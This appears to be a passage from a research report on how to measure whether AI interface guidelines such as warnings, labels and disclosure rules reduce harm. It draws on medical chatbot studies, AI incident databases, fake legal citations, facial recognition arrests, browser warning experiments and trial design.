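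A line such as "this chatbot can make mistakes" would do little to prompt users to mention a symptom such as a stiff neck, or to help them tell the right suggestion from the wrong ones. The medical disclaimers that have almost vanished from chatbots' answers had the same weakness, although those that told people to see a doctor at least offered a safe alternative.

A chatbot might work better if it asked about missing symptoms before giving an opinion, which is close to Microsoft's Guideline 10, "scope services when in doubt". It could then start with the most dangerous possibility and say plainly what to do about it. These are reasonable guesses, but Bean and colleagues did not test them. Like the Penda trials, their experiment did not compare two designs of the same tool.

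The results also suggest that better communication between people and models could improve how often people name a condition correctly much more than how often they choose the right action. The models alone outperformed the people using them by about 60 percentage points at naming a condition, but by only about 12 points at choosing what to do. The models alone chose the wrong action in nearly 44% of cases, which no interface could have made up for. A patient is also more likely to come to harm by staying at home when she needs an ambulance than by failing to name her illness.

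Newer models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users or widen the gap between the knowledge models have and what people get from them. The participants were also paid £2.25 each to pretend to be ill. Someone with a real headache could describe it from experience instead of from a page of text, but might be too frightened or unwell to type carefully.

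When Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients' scores also did not predict which cases people would find difficult. Companies therefore have reason to test safety features on people, because testing only on simulated users could easily make an ineffective warning look effective.

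### Labels on AI-generated content

Adam's Law also covers notices to children who are "receiving content generated by" AI, which includes labels on text and pictures. These labels show where the content came from, but not whether it is accurate. An article about a medicine may be correct even if AI wrote it. Readers might also take the lack of a label as a sign that an article is reliable, although a human-written article may be dangerously wrong.

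Labels make more sense for content that does harm only if people mistake its origin, such as a fake recording of a relative asking for money. But a fraudster who makes such a recording has a strong incentive to leave the label off. A label that depends on the maker's cooperation can therefore prevent unintended confusion while doing almost nothing about fraud. To reduce deliberate misuse, a message has to reach the person planning the harm and change their mind.

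### Warning people who look for illegal material

The reThink project ran a large field test of such a message on Pornhub's UK site, not on a generative AI service. People who searched for sexual images of children saw a warning and a chatbot, which encouraged them to contact Stop It Now, a service that helps people change this behaviour. One of the project's backers, the child protection charity the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, also paid for Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues' review of earlier research on such messages, *Online messages to reduce users’ engagement with child sexual abuse material*.

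The University of Tasmania's evaluation, published in 2024, found a statistically significant fall in searches for sexual videos of children while the chatbot was running. According to the NWG Network, a single warning stopped people in 82% of sessions.

The evaluation had no randomised control group, so the 82% figure can't show how many of these people would have stopped anyway. If 70 of every 100 sessions would have ended the same way without a warning, because the person got no results and gave up, then the warning stopped 12 more, or 40% of the 30 that would otherwise have continued. If 82 would have ended that way regardless, the warning had no effect.

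The fall in searches is better evidence because it comes from a comparison over time. But people may have moved to other sites or learned words that did not trigger the warning, and neither would help the children in the images. Other changes to the site, or news about police investigations, could also have reduced searches during the same period. A stronger test would have shown the chatbot in a random half of these sessions and only the existing block in the rest.

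Few people accepted the offer of help. Between March 2022 and August 2023, the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information and 490 visits to the Stop It Now website. That is about one request for every 1,700 appearances and one visit for every 5,700. The shares of people who responded must be higher, since some users saw the chatbot more than once. People could also stop searching without asking for help, so the low figures don't show that the warning failed as a deterrent.

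It's hard to say how well this would carry over to generative AI. Warnings might work better there because many users have accounts linked to their names and payment details. If the company warns them that it has recorded a request and will close the account after another, they have something to lose. But rephrasing a request to a chatbot sometimes gets a different answer, so persistence may work more often than it does with a blocked search term. And people who run freely available models on their own computers may never see a warning.

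The effect of a warning probably also depends on the type of offender. Someone who acts on impulse, or tells himself that nobody will notice, may stop when a message shows that his behavior has been noticed. A professional fraudster already knows that his work is illegal and earns money from it, so a warning might mainly help him learn which wording to avoid next time.

AI companies could measure these effects fairly easily. When a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the company could add a warning for a random half of users and compare how often each group tries again. No company appears to have published the results of such a test. A fall in detected attempts would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that people gave up, opened new accounts, or got better at disguising what they wanted.

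## What can incident records show?

Incident records collect cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. They describe real accidents and misuse, whereas most experiments use errors that researchers planted. People can learn a lot from these records about how things go wrong, but it is much harder to tell from them whether a guideline has made harm less common.

### Three public records

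The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue whose editors turn submitted reports, often news stories, into entries. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents based on more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) by its founder, Sean McGregor.

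The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news articles rather than from submitted reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then picks out and classifies the incidents.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a register called MAUDE of suspected problems with medical devices. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, manufacturers, distributors and facilities such as hospitals must report to it, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

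| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MAUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main details in an entry | Developer, deployer, harmed party, systems involved | Sector, country, people affected, severity, type of harm | Device, manufacturer, type of event, dates, written description |
| Where a faulty interface or warning might appear | In a linked report, if the writer mentioned it | In a news article, if the journalist mentioned it | In the description, or in a code for the type of problem |

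None of the three has a standard field for the guideline a designer followed or the wording of the warning a user saw. If a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose, an entry would probably include the chatbot, its developer and the harm, but it might not include whether the screen showed a notice like Gemini's "double-check it". Without that detail, nobody can separate incidents with a warning from those without one.

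MAUDE comes closest to recording problems with the interface. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports on AI devices into 27 international problem categories. One covers software, and others in the same scheme cover the interface between person and device, labelling, instructions and training. But the study recorded only whether each device had ever had a given type of problem reported, so a device with one report of a confusing screen would look the same as a device with 500.

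MAUDE may also miss the accidents most relevant to this report. By August 2024 the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI, and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well a system built for all medical devices captures problems with AI devices. MAUDE is likely to miss cases of overreliance. If a radiologist accepts an AI's finding that a scan is clear, and another doctor finds the tumour a year later, neither may realise that the software played a part.

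### Deciding what caused an incident

Researchers can reread the reports and judge the causes themselves. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a classification for the AI Incident Database that covers the harm, the organisations and technologies involved, and the circumstances. Two people classify each incident independently and others review their work, according to the database's *CSETv0*. The classification is meant to describe harms, not to count how many a better warning would have prevented.

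A count of that kind would need strong agreement between coders. Suppose two coders read 1,000 incidents and each blames a poor interface for 10% of them. If both chose at random, they would still agree on about 82% of the incidents, because each would leave most of them unmarked. Agreement of 85% would therefore be little better than chance.

Language models could greatly reduce the work of coding incidents. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses them to apply new categories to old incidents. This would let researchers add a category for missing warnings without rereading thousands of reports, but a model can't recover details the original journalist left out.

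### Why the totals are hard to interpret

Air travel illustrates what incident records can show when exposure is known. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. AI companies rarely publish the number of queries or consultations they handle, and mileage figures are also lacking for the American crash reports on partly automated cars.

The number of reports in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled between 2024 and May 2026. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, journalists may have become more interested in its failures, or editors may have worked through a backlog, but the total alone is not enough to determine the cause.

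News coverage is a particularly unreliable guide to trends. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorted media reports into 14 themes and tracked each theme's share of the coverage. A theme can lose share without becoming less common. If articles about child safety doubled and articles about privacy stayed the same, privacy's share would fall.

Warnings that work also rarely appear in incident records. If a nurse reads a warning, checks a dose and corrects it, there is usually no injury to report and no news story. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but only after someone has noticed and written about them. The records can therefore contain mostly failed warnings even if most warnings work.

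### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings should be easier to study, since anyone can check whether a citation is real and judges often publish what they find. Language models sometimes invent court decisions that look genuine, and a lawyer who cites one in a filing without checking it commits inattentive misuse. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a database of such cases in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

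Charlotin's database includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and some in which the court only discussed the possibility. He does not try to track every fake citation. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database in October and found that 587 of its 1,492 American entries involved lawyers. In 466 of these, the AI tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so there is no way to tell from the entry what warnings the tool displayed.

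Courts and professional bodies reacted early. By June 2023, federal judges were requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI (Christoff and Riley, 2023, *Federal Judges Revise Court Rules to Require Certification*). Later that month, a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case in which lawyers were penalized over their use of AI. In 2024, the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512 on lawyers' duties when they use generative AI. More judges added certification requirements in 2025 (Martinson, 2025, *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*).

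Courts have taken different approaches to rules on AI use. An Illinois magistrate judge withdrew his order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for its whole region but decided against it. Florida's highest court adopted a statewide rule in 2026 to replace its local courts' varied orders, according to the National Law Review. The rule requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist.

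Meanwhile, the number of cases grew quickly. Charlotin's database contained about 712 court decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). In April 2026, Charlotin put the total above 1,200 and said the rate was still increasing (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026).

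The trend then seemed to reverse in 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Someone might conclude from 2025 alone that the guidance had failed, or from 2026 alone that it had begun to work.

Part of the recent fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The 712 decisions from the end of 2025 and the four figures for 2026 add up to 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. The most likely explanation is that Charlotin kept finding older decisions he had missed. If so, he will probably add more cases to the latest quarters too.

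If the decline is real, it could be due to better technology, and Charlotin attributes most of it to improved AI models and tools. Judges might also have stopped writing about fake citations as they became routine, which would lower the count without any change in lawyers' behaviour. Fewer invented cases would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI can also produce arguments that hurt the client, which are much harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

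### How cases can double while the rate halves

In an invented example, recorded cases double from one year to the next. Knowing how many filings people prepare with AI would help us judge the guidance.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Recorded cases of invented citations | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded cases per 1,000 AI-assisted filings | 10 | 5 |

The rate halves because the use of AI grows fourfold. The improvement could be larger if judges also became better at spotting invented citations. If they caught a quarter of the filings containing them in the first year and half in the second, there were 400 such filings each year, and the true rate fell from 4% to 1%. Even so, these figures wouldn't show whether a court order, a better model or fear of a fine caused the drop.

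In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 U.S. federal court complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit). The share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that in Santa Clara County, California, researchers found almost no sign of AI in complaints from 2022 but found it in over a third of those they examined from 2026.

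Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in just over nine months of 2026, about a 90-fold increase. An 18-fold rise in AI use would not explain all of that. Lawyers might have become more careless, but judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for fakes, and Charlotin only started collecting cases in 2025.

These estimates of AI use are too rough to support a precise rate. Shah and Levy's sample averages about 200 complaints a year, so 1% is about two complaints. Complaints also usually cite fewer cases than later legal arguments do. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors can miss paraphrased AI text. In one study it cites, paraphrasing cut detection from 70.3% to 4.6%.

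The Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own method with filings from Charlotin's database, so it detects documents that resemble those in which AI is known to have invented material. It could therefore miss lawyers who follow the guidance, because an AI draft that a lawyer has carefully rewritten and checked may look quite different.

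These rough estimates help interpret the decline in recorded cases in 2026. Use of AI was almost certainly still growing. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly law students, said they had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings involved AI but fewer led to a recorded case, the rate of recorded cases per AI-assisted filing fell faster than their total number.

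### Do disclosure orders make a difference?

A comparison of courts with and without disclosure orders would be more informative than a national total of fake citations, but nobody appears to have published one. The federal trial courts in Nebraska and Hawaii require lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that they have verified its output, while the Illinois Supreme Court advises judges not to require disclosure. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) describes these differences and concludes that disclosure requirements "are not working", but its evidence is the national total. That total could rise as AI use grows, even if the requirements prevented half of all fake citations.

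A simple count for each court could also be misleading. Judges may adopt an order because they have already seen several fakes, and may then look more closely for others. For both reasons, a court with an order could have more recorded cases than its neighbour.

American lawyers already had to certify that existing law supported their claims, and the article argues more convincingly that another signature is unlikely to stop a lawyer who ignored that duty. It proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite, so that the filing system can reject any citation without one. Like a lockout in a car, this check does not rely on a warning, but it would not catch a lawyer who attached a real case and described it wrongly.

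Professional guidance also reaches only some of the people involved. The Bar Association's opinion is addressed to lawyers, but according to Vaquill, 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%) concern people representing themselves. The share is similar in Britain, at 64% of the 100 confirmed or suspected entries in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, since that depends on how much each group uses AI.

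Shah and Levy found that people representing themselves brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 financial year, excluding prisoners' cases, up from about 11% historically. The total number of fake citations could therefore rise even if every lawyer followed the guidance.

### How people ignore a written rule

Individual cases are better evidence than the totals for judging whether a rule failed on a particular occasion. They can prove that it did, and they often show how.

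Some lawyers seem to have trusted a product because it was made for their profession. In *Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented or false material in 17% to 33% of answers from specialised legal research tools. A lawyer who had read only about ChatGPT's mistakes might not expect specialised tools to make so many.

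Others discovered the errors and hid them. Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, realised before a hearing that his filing contained fake cases, said nothing to the court and then blamed an intern. A notice about AI errors could hardly have helped at that stage, because he already knew the cases were fake.

Police use of facial recognition is a more serious example. The software compares a face, often from a security camera, with a collection of photographs and suggests possible matches. Many police departments tell officers to treat a match only as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers often did not. It examined 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. It also identified eight people in the United States whom police had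 wrongfully arrested after a match.

One of them was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. The document that gave investigators his name carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not grounds for an arrest. A detective still put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. The contractor had not witnessed the theft, only watched the video.

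The software and the contractor both picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so the contractor's identification was not independent evidence. An officer could believe it confirmed the match when it only repeated the comparison. A rule that requires only "more evidence" would still allow this mistake. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed to stop making arrests based only on a facial recognition match followed by a photo line-up.

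The Post's findings do not show how often the original rules worked. When an officer checks a suspect's alibi and drops a false match, there is no arrest for a journalist to investigate. Police also rarely tell the public when they use the software, so the number of wrongful arrests could be well above eight.

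## Which studies could settle the question?

Incident records have no comparison group, and most trials of AI tools have the wrong one. A test of a guideline has to compare two interfaces for the same AI system. If A is the ordinary interface and B is the one that follows the guideline, the effect is:

harm rate with B − harm rate with A,

for similar people doing similar tasks. A negative number means that the guideline prevents harm.

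Researchers rarely measure whether design guidelines reduce accidents or misuse. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how language models affect what people can do. The interviews covered 16 studies, and 15 of these were randomised trials that compared people with and without access to a model. The Penda trial made the same comparison.

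A trial could compare clinicians working without AI, clinicians using the AI with interface A, and clinicians using it with interface B. This would test both which interface works better and whether the tool is better than no AI.

### How many people would a trial need?

A standard formula gives the approximate number of people for each group, or arm, of a trial:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

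Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm with the two interfaces. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

Treatment failed for about 2.0% of patients in the Penda trial. If a better interface cut that to 1.6%, a trial would need about 17,300 patients per arm to detect the difference (7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004²).

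That assumes researchers can assign each patient separately. If they assign clinicians instead, they need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Even if the intra-cluster correlation, which measures this similarity, is only 0.01, having 90 patients per clinician raises the required number by a factor of 1 + (90 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.89. Each arm would then need about 32,800 patients and 364 clinicians, whereas the Penda trial had 103 clinicians in total. A trial with 364 clinicians per arm is feasible for a national health service but too large for a chain of 16 clinics.

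Detecting a fall in rarer harms takes much larger trials. The table gives the size needed for a one-fifth fall in each of four outcomes, without adjusting for clustering.

| Outcome | Fall to detect | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a planted error | 50% to 40% | 385 planted errors |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 patients |
| Near miss | 0.5% to 0.4% | 70,000 uses |
| Serious injury | 1 to 0.8 per 100,000 uses | 35 million uses |

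For the last three outcomes, the trial needs about 350 bad outcomes in one arm and 280 in the other, however rare they are.

A popular chatbot could supply 70 million uses quickly, but the company that makes it seldom learns what happens to users afterwards. If the company heard about only one injury in ten, it would need about 350 million uses per arm. The result could also be biased if the interface affected reporting. For example, a warning with a "report a problem" link might prevent injuries while increasing the number reported.

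Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose a stricter standard for new causal claims, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. That would raise the number of patients needed from 17,300 to about 29,400. The larger trial is probably worthwhile for a result that regulators will write into law, but less so for an inexpensive change that a company can easily reverse.

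### When near misses can stand in for harm

A near miss is an error that could have hurt someone but did not, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches. If there were 500 near misses for every injury, a trial that counted near misses instead of injuries would need about 70,000 uses per arm rather than 35 million.

Near misses can stand in for injuries only if the interface leaves the ratio between them roughly unchanged. A display that prevented only trivial mistakes would reduce near misses without reducing injuries, so researchers should decide in advance which errors are dangerous and count only those.

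The interface must also not affect how people record near misses. If only one version has a button for correcting the AI, that version would log its corrections, while clinicians using the other might fix the same errors without leaving a record. It is better to have near misses counted by someone outside the experiment, such as a pharmacist who does not know which version the doctor used.

### How Google tested a warning on live users

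Google's Chrome team has already run the right kind of experiment on browser warnings. When a browser can't confirm that its connection to a website is private, it stops and warns the user. Sometimes an attacker is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has set up the site incorrectly.

Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland*, observed over 25 million real security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Firefox users turned back at nearly 70% of warnings about private connections, while Chrome users turned back at only about 30%. When Google showed Chrome users a version of Firefox's warning, the share who turned back rose only to 44%. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) attributed a third to a half of the gap between the browsers to design. Comparing injury rates for two companies' chatbots could likewise mislead people about the effect of design, because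 the companies have different users.

Felt and colleagues then wrote a new warning that replaced technical terms such as "certificate" with plain language about attackers stealing passwords or messages. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and required users to click "Advanced" to find the link for continuing. For a month in 2014, the team randomly assigned a small share of people using pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings.

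| Warning | Users turned back |
|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |

This is a good experiment because it tested the new text on its own (second row). The text made a difference of 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, so nearly all of the improvement came from the design. If the team had tested only the complete redesign, it might have concluded that plain language makes people safer.

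Surveys would have supported the same wrong conclusion. In a separate test with 7,537 responses, the new text raised the share of people who understood the source of the threat from 37.7% to 49.2%. This was the best result of the five browser texts tested, but no better than guessing between the question's two possible answers. Better understanding did not lead to noticeably safer behaviour.

The improvement also lasted. After Google released the grey version to everyone, the share of warnings at which users turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later. But most people saw at most one such warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to it. A notice that appears with every chatbot answer might lose its effect much faster.

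Even this experiment did not measure harm, because Google could not tell which warnings signalled real attacks. If one warning in 1,000 did, nearly all of the 274 extra people the new design turned back per 1,000 warnings would have been in no danger. Felt and colleagues also worried that some people might not find the hidden link and would switch to another browser.

AI companies could run similar experiments with their own notices, double-check buttons and permission requests. Coding agents would be a good place to start, because the company can see some of the harm. The company could count how often users restore deleted files or undo a change soon after approving it. The main weakness is that companies see only what happens inside their products. A chatbot maker can tell whether a user clicked on a source, but not whether she took the wrong dose of a medicine.

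### Measuring what happens after months of use

People may start to ignore a warning after seeing it many times, or they may gradually learn when to trust it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which can also be used to compare interfaces if "the feature" means the part of the interface being tested.

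| Effect | Who is compared, at the same point in the trial |
|---|---|
| Global | People who have always had the feature, and people who have never had it |
| Immediate | People using it for the first time, and people who have never had it |
| Habituation | People who have always had it, and people using it for the first time |
| Skilling | People who have just lost it, and people who have never had it |

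The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose a warning prevents ten errors per 1,000 decisions when doctors first see it, but only four after three months. The immediate effect is ten errors prevented, and habituation reduces this by six, leaving a global effect of four. An experiment that lasted one afternoon would measure only the immediate effect.

An AI tool's effect on its users' skills matters when the tool fails or a company withdraws it. If doctors who lose an AI tool make more errors than doctors who never had it, the tool has weakened their skills.

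Many trials randomly decide, case by case, whether a doctor sees the algorithm's advice. This is convenient, but each doctor then experiences a weaker version of both conditions. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and seeing its advice makes a doctor 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it at first and 30 points more likely once she is used to seeing it for every patient. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, constant use would eventually raise her accuracy by 24 points. If the trial showed her the advice for only half of her patients, her tendency to agree with it would grow half as much, and the measured gain would be 16 points.

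Alert fatigue can bias a trial in the other direction. Doctors who see alerts for only half of their patients may pay more attention to each one than they would if the hospital turned alerts on for everyone. The American trial of kidney alerts may have had this problem because it assigned patients, not doctors, to the two groups.

Wang and Baiocchi's alternative is a "stepped double wedge". Some people have the feature throughout the trial and some never have it. Others get it at different, randomly chosen times, or start with it and lose it at different times. Researchers can then estimate all four effects, but less precisely. In simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to have a smaller overall error than the case-by-case method when habits were strong, and more than about 3,700 when they were weak.

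If clinicians in the same building are assigned different interfaces, those with the old one may pick up habits from colleagues with the new one. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole clinics, but then they have fewer units to compare, and one unusual clinic can distort the result. They should at least make sure each clinic, or each type of clinic, is well represented in every arm, because an imbalance between clinics made the Penda results hard to interpret.

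### Staggered rollouts, recalls and legal deadlines

A company or hospital that intends to give everyone a new interface can still run a trial by randomising the order in which users get it. If a tenth of users get it each week, researchers can compare those who have it with those who are waiting. Both groups use the product at the same time, so news stories, seasonal illnesses and most model updates affect them equally. The comparison ends when the last group gets the new interface, so a quick rollout can't reveal slow changes in behaviour.

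When a recall sends everyone the fix as soon as possible, researchers lose the chance to compare updated cars with cars still waiting. Outsiders could have made that comparison if Tesla had sent its 2023 Autopilot update to cars in random order over a few weeks and published crashes and miles driven for each group. A few weeks might have been too short to detect a change in fatal crashes, but it would have been long enough to measure how often drivers ignored warnings. The last cars to be updated would have waited little longer than in an ordinary software release.

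New laws create natural experiments when they change the interface for some people and not for others. The simplest analysis compares the change in harms where the law applies with the change elsewhere. Suppose a state requires break reminders in chatbots, and harms there fall from 50 to 40 per million users, while in other states they fall from 50 to 45. The estimated effect of the law is five fewer harms per million users, because harms would probably have fallen by five without the law.

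This method assumes that harms would otherwise have followed the same trend in both places. That assumption could fail when California's time limits for children begin in July 2027, or when the European Union's human oversight duties begin that December. Companies may comply early, or change their products everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions. They may also introduce several safety features for the same deadline. And if a law requires companies to report incidents as well as prevent them, recorded incidents could rise even if fewer occur.

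Researchers could also compare people a month below an age limit, who get the protections for children, with people a month above it, who don't but are otherwise very similar. A sharp difference in harm at the cut-off would be good evidence that the protections have an effect. But teenagers can lie about their age, and a birthday can change other things, such as whether they still live at home.

### The checklist that stopped working when it became compulsory

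The history of the surgical safety checklist shows the risk of relying on simple before-and-after studies. In a 2009 study, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. The organisation estimated that the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and hospitals around the world adopted it.

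Ontario soon required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they introduced the checklist.

| | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
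|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days or in hospital | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

These results rule out a near-halving of deaths like the one in the original study, but not a smaller benefit. A fall from 0.71% to 0.65% would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations in the second period. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 295,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as this study had.

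Urbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing result. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but staff may have ticked the boxes without discussing the items. Staff at a Dutch hospital fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Ontario did not require team training, while most of the other studies with large benefits had combined a checklist with training or a wider safety programme. Staff in the early studies also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful.

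The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial response to the study in which Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that hospitals were using the checklist as often as they said. In a reply published by Longwoods, people who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and feared that the study would harm patients. These critics may be right about the checklist itself, but a regulator also needs to know what happens when hospitals must use it, including hospitals that do so half-heartedly.

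The same could easily happen with an interaction guideline. A confidence display might work well for a team that volunteered to test it and coached its staff, but do nothing for companies that add it to comply with the AI Act. Trials should therefore include ordinary organisations, give them only the support that a law would provide, and record whether people use the feature as intended.

Ontario could also have run a much better study. Its hospitals adopted the checklist at different times between June 2008 and September 2010, but they chose their own dates, and 37 of the 101 started in the same month. If the ministry had assigned the dates by lot, it could have run a randomised trial of 101 hospitals for little more than the cost of the policy.

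### Planted errors in real work

Planting errors is the easiest way to find out whether an interface helps people catch mistakes, because researchers don't have to wait for the AI to make them. If users accept 50% of the planted errors with interface A and 40% with interface B, about 385 errors with each interface are enough to detect the difference.

Errors are unrealistically common in most of these experiments, but a hospital could avoid that by adding fictional patients to radiologists' normal queues. With one planted error in every 100 cases, the experiment would need 38,500 cases per arm. A hundred radiologists who each read 50 scans a day would finish both arms in about three working weeks, or somewhat longer to account for some being consistently more careful than others. The hospital would remove the fictional patients before anyone acted on the reports, so nobody would get the wrong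 treatment.

Researchers can combine the result with the AI's real error rate to estimate the effect on patients. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000, reducing acceptance of those mistakes from 50% to 40% would prevent about one accepted mistake in every 10,000 cases. If the planted errors are more obvious than the AI's own mistakes, the interface will look better than it is. Planting copies of mistakes the same system has made would help avoid this problem.

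### Predicting how untested designs will perform

No company can run a large trial of every possible design. Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking experiment to predict the accuracy of designs they had not yet tried. They first showed people the AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, and measured how often people gave the right answer at each level of AI confidence. With those figures, they could calculate the expected accuracy of any rule for deciding which statements the AI handles alone and what people see for the others.

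In an invented example, an AI with accurate confidence scores is 95% sure of its answer in 60% of cases and 60% sure in the rest. People who see its advice are right in 88% of the confident cases and 70% of the uncertain ones. If people decide every case, their accuracy will be 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 70%, or about 81%. If the AI decides the confident cases alone and people decide the rest, accuracy will be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70%, or 85%.

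When Agarwal and colleagues tested five designs on people, the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. One design showed people only three levels of confidence instead of an exact probability, and it worked about as well as the full version.

The method assumes that people respond to a given level of confidence in the same way under every design. To avoid effects of presentation, the researchers expressed all the advice as probabilities, including in the traffic-light version. The method can therefore predict the effect of showing people different information, but not the effect of a colour, a pop-up or a change of wording. This gap is important for guidelines because those were the changes that mattered in Google's experiment.

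In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use saved cases to choose a rule for when an AI agent should pass its work to a human. They pick the rule that needs the least human review to reach a target on one set of cases, then test it on held-out cases. In a clinical audit task, two agents were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own. To reach a target of 76%, they needed human review in 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively. The second agent was better at signalling which of its answers needed checking.

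Researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells AI evaluation, developed the framework. It assumes how well human reviewers perform instead of measuring it, so the real figures could be worse if reviewers miss errors. Methods like these are most useful for narrowing a long list of designs to two or three that deserve a proper trial.

### Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah is letting AI systems prescribe medicine while physicians gradually reduce their checks. In the newest pilot, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah added two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans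 (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

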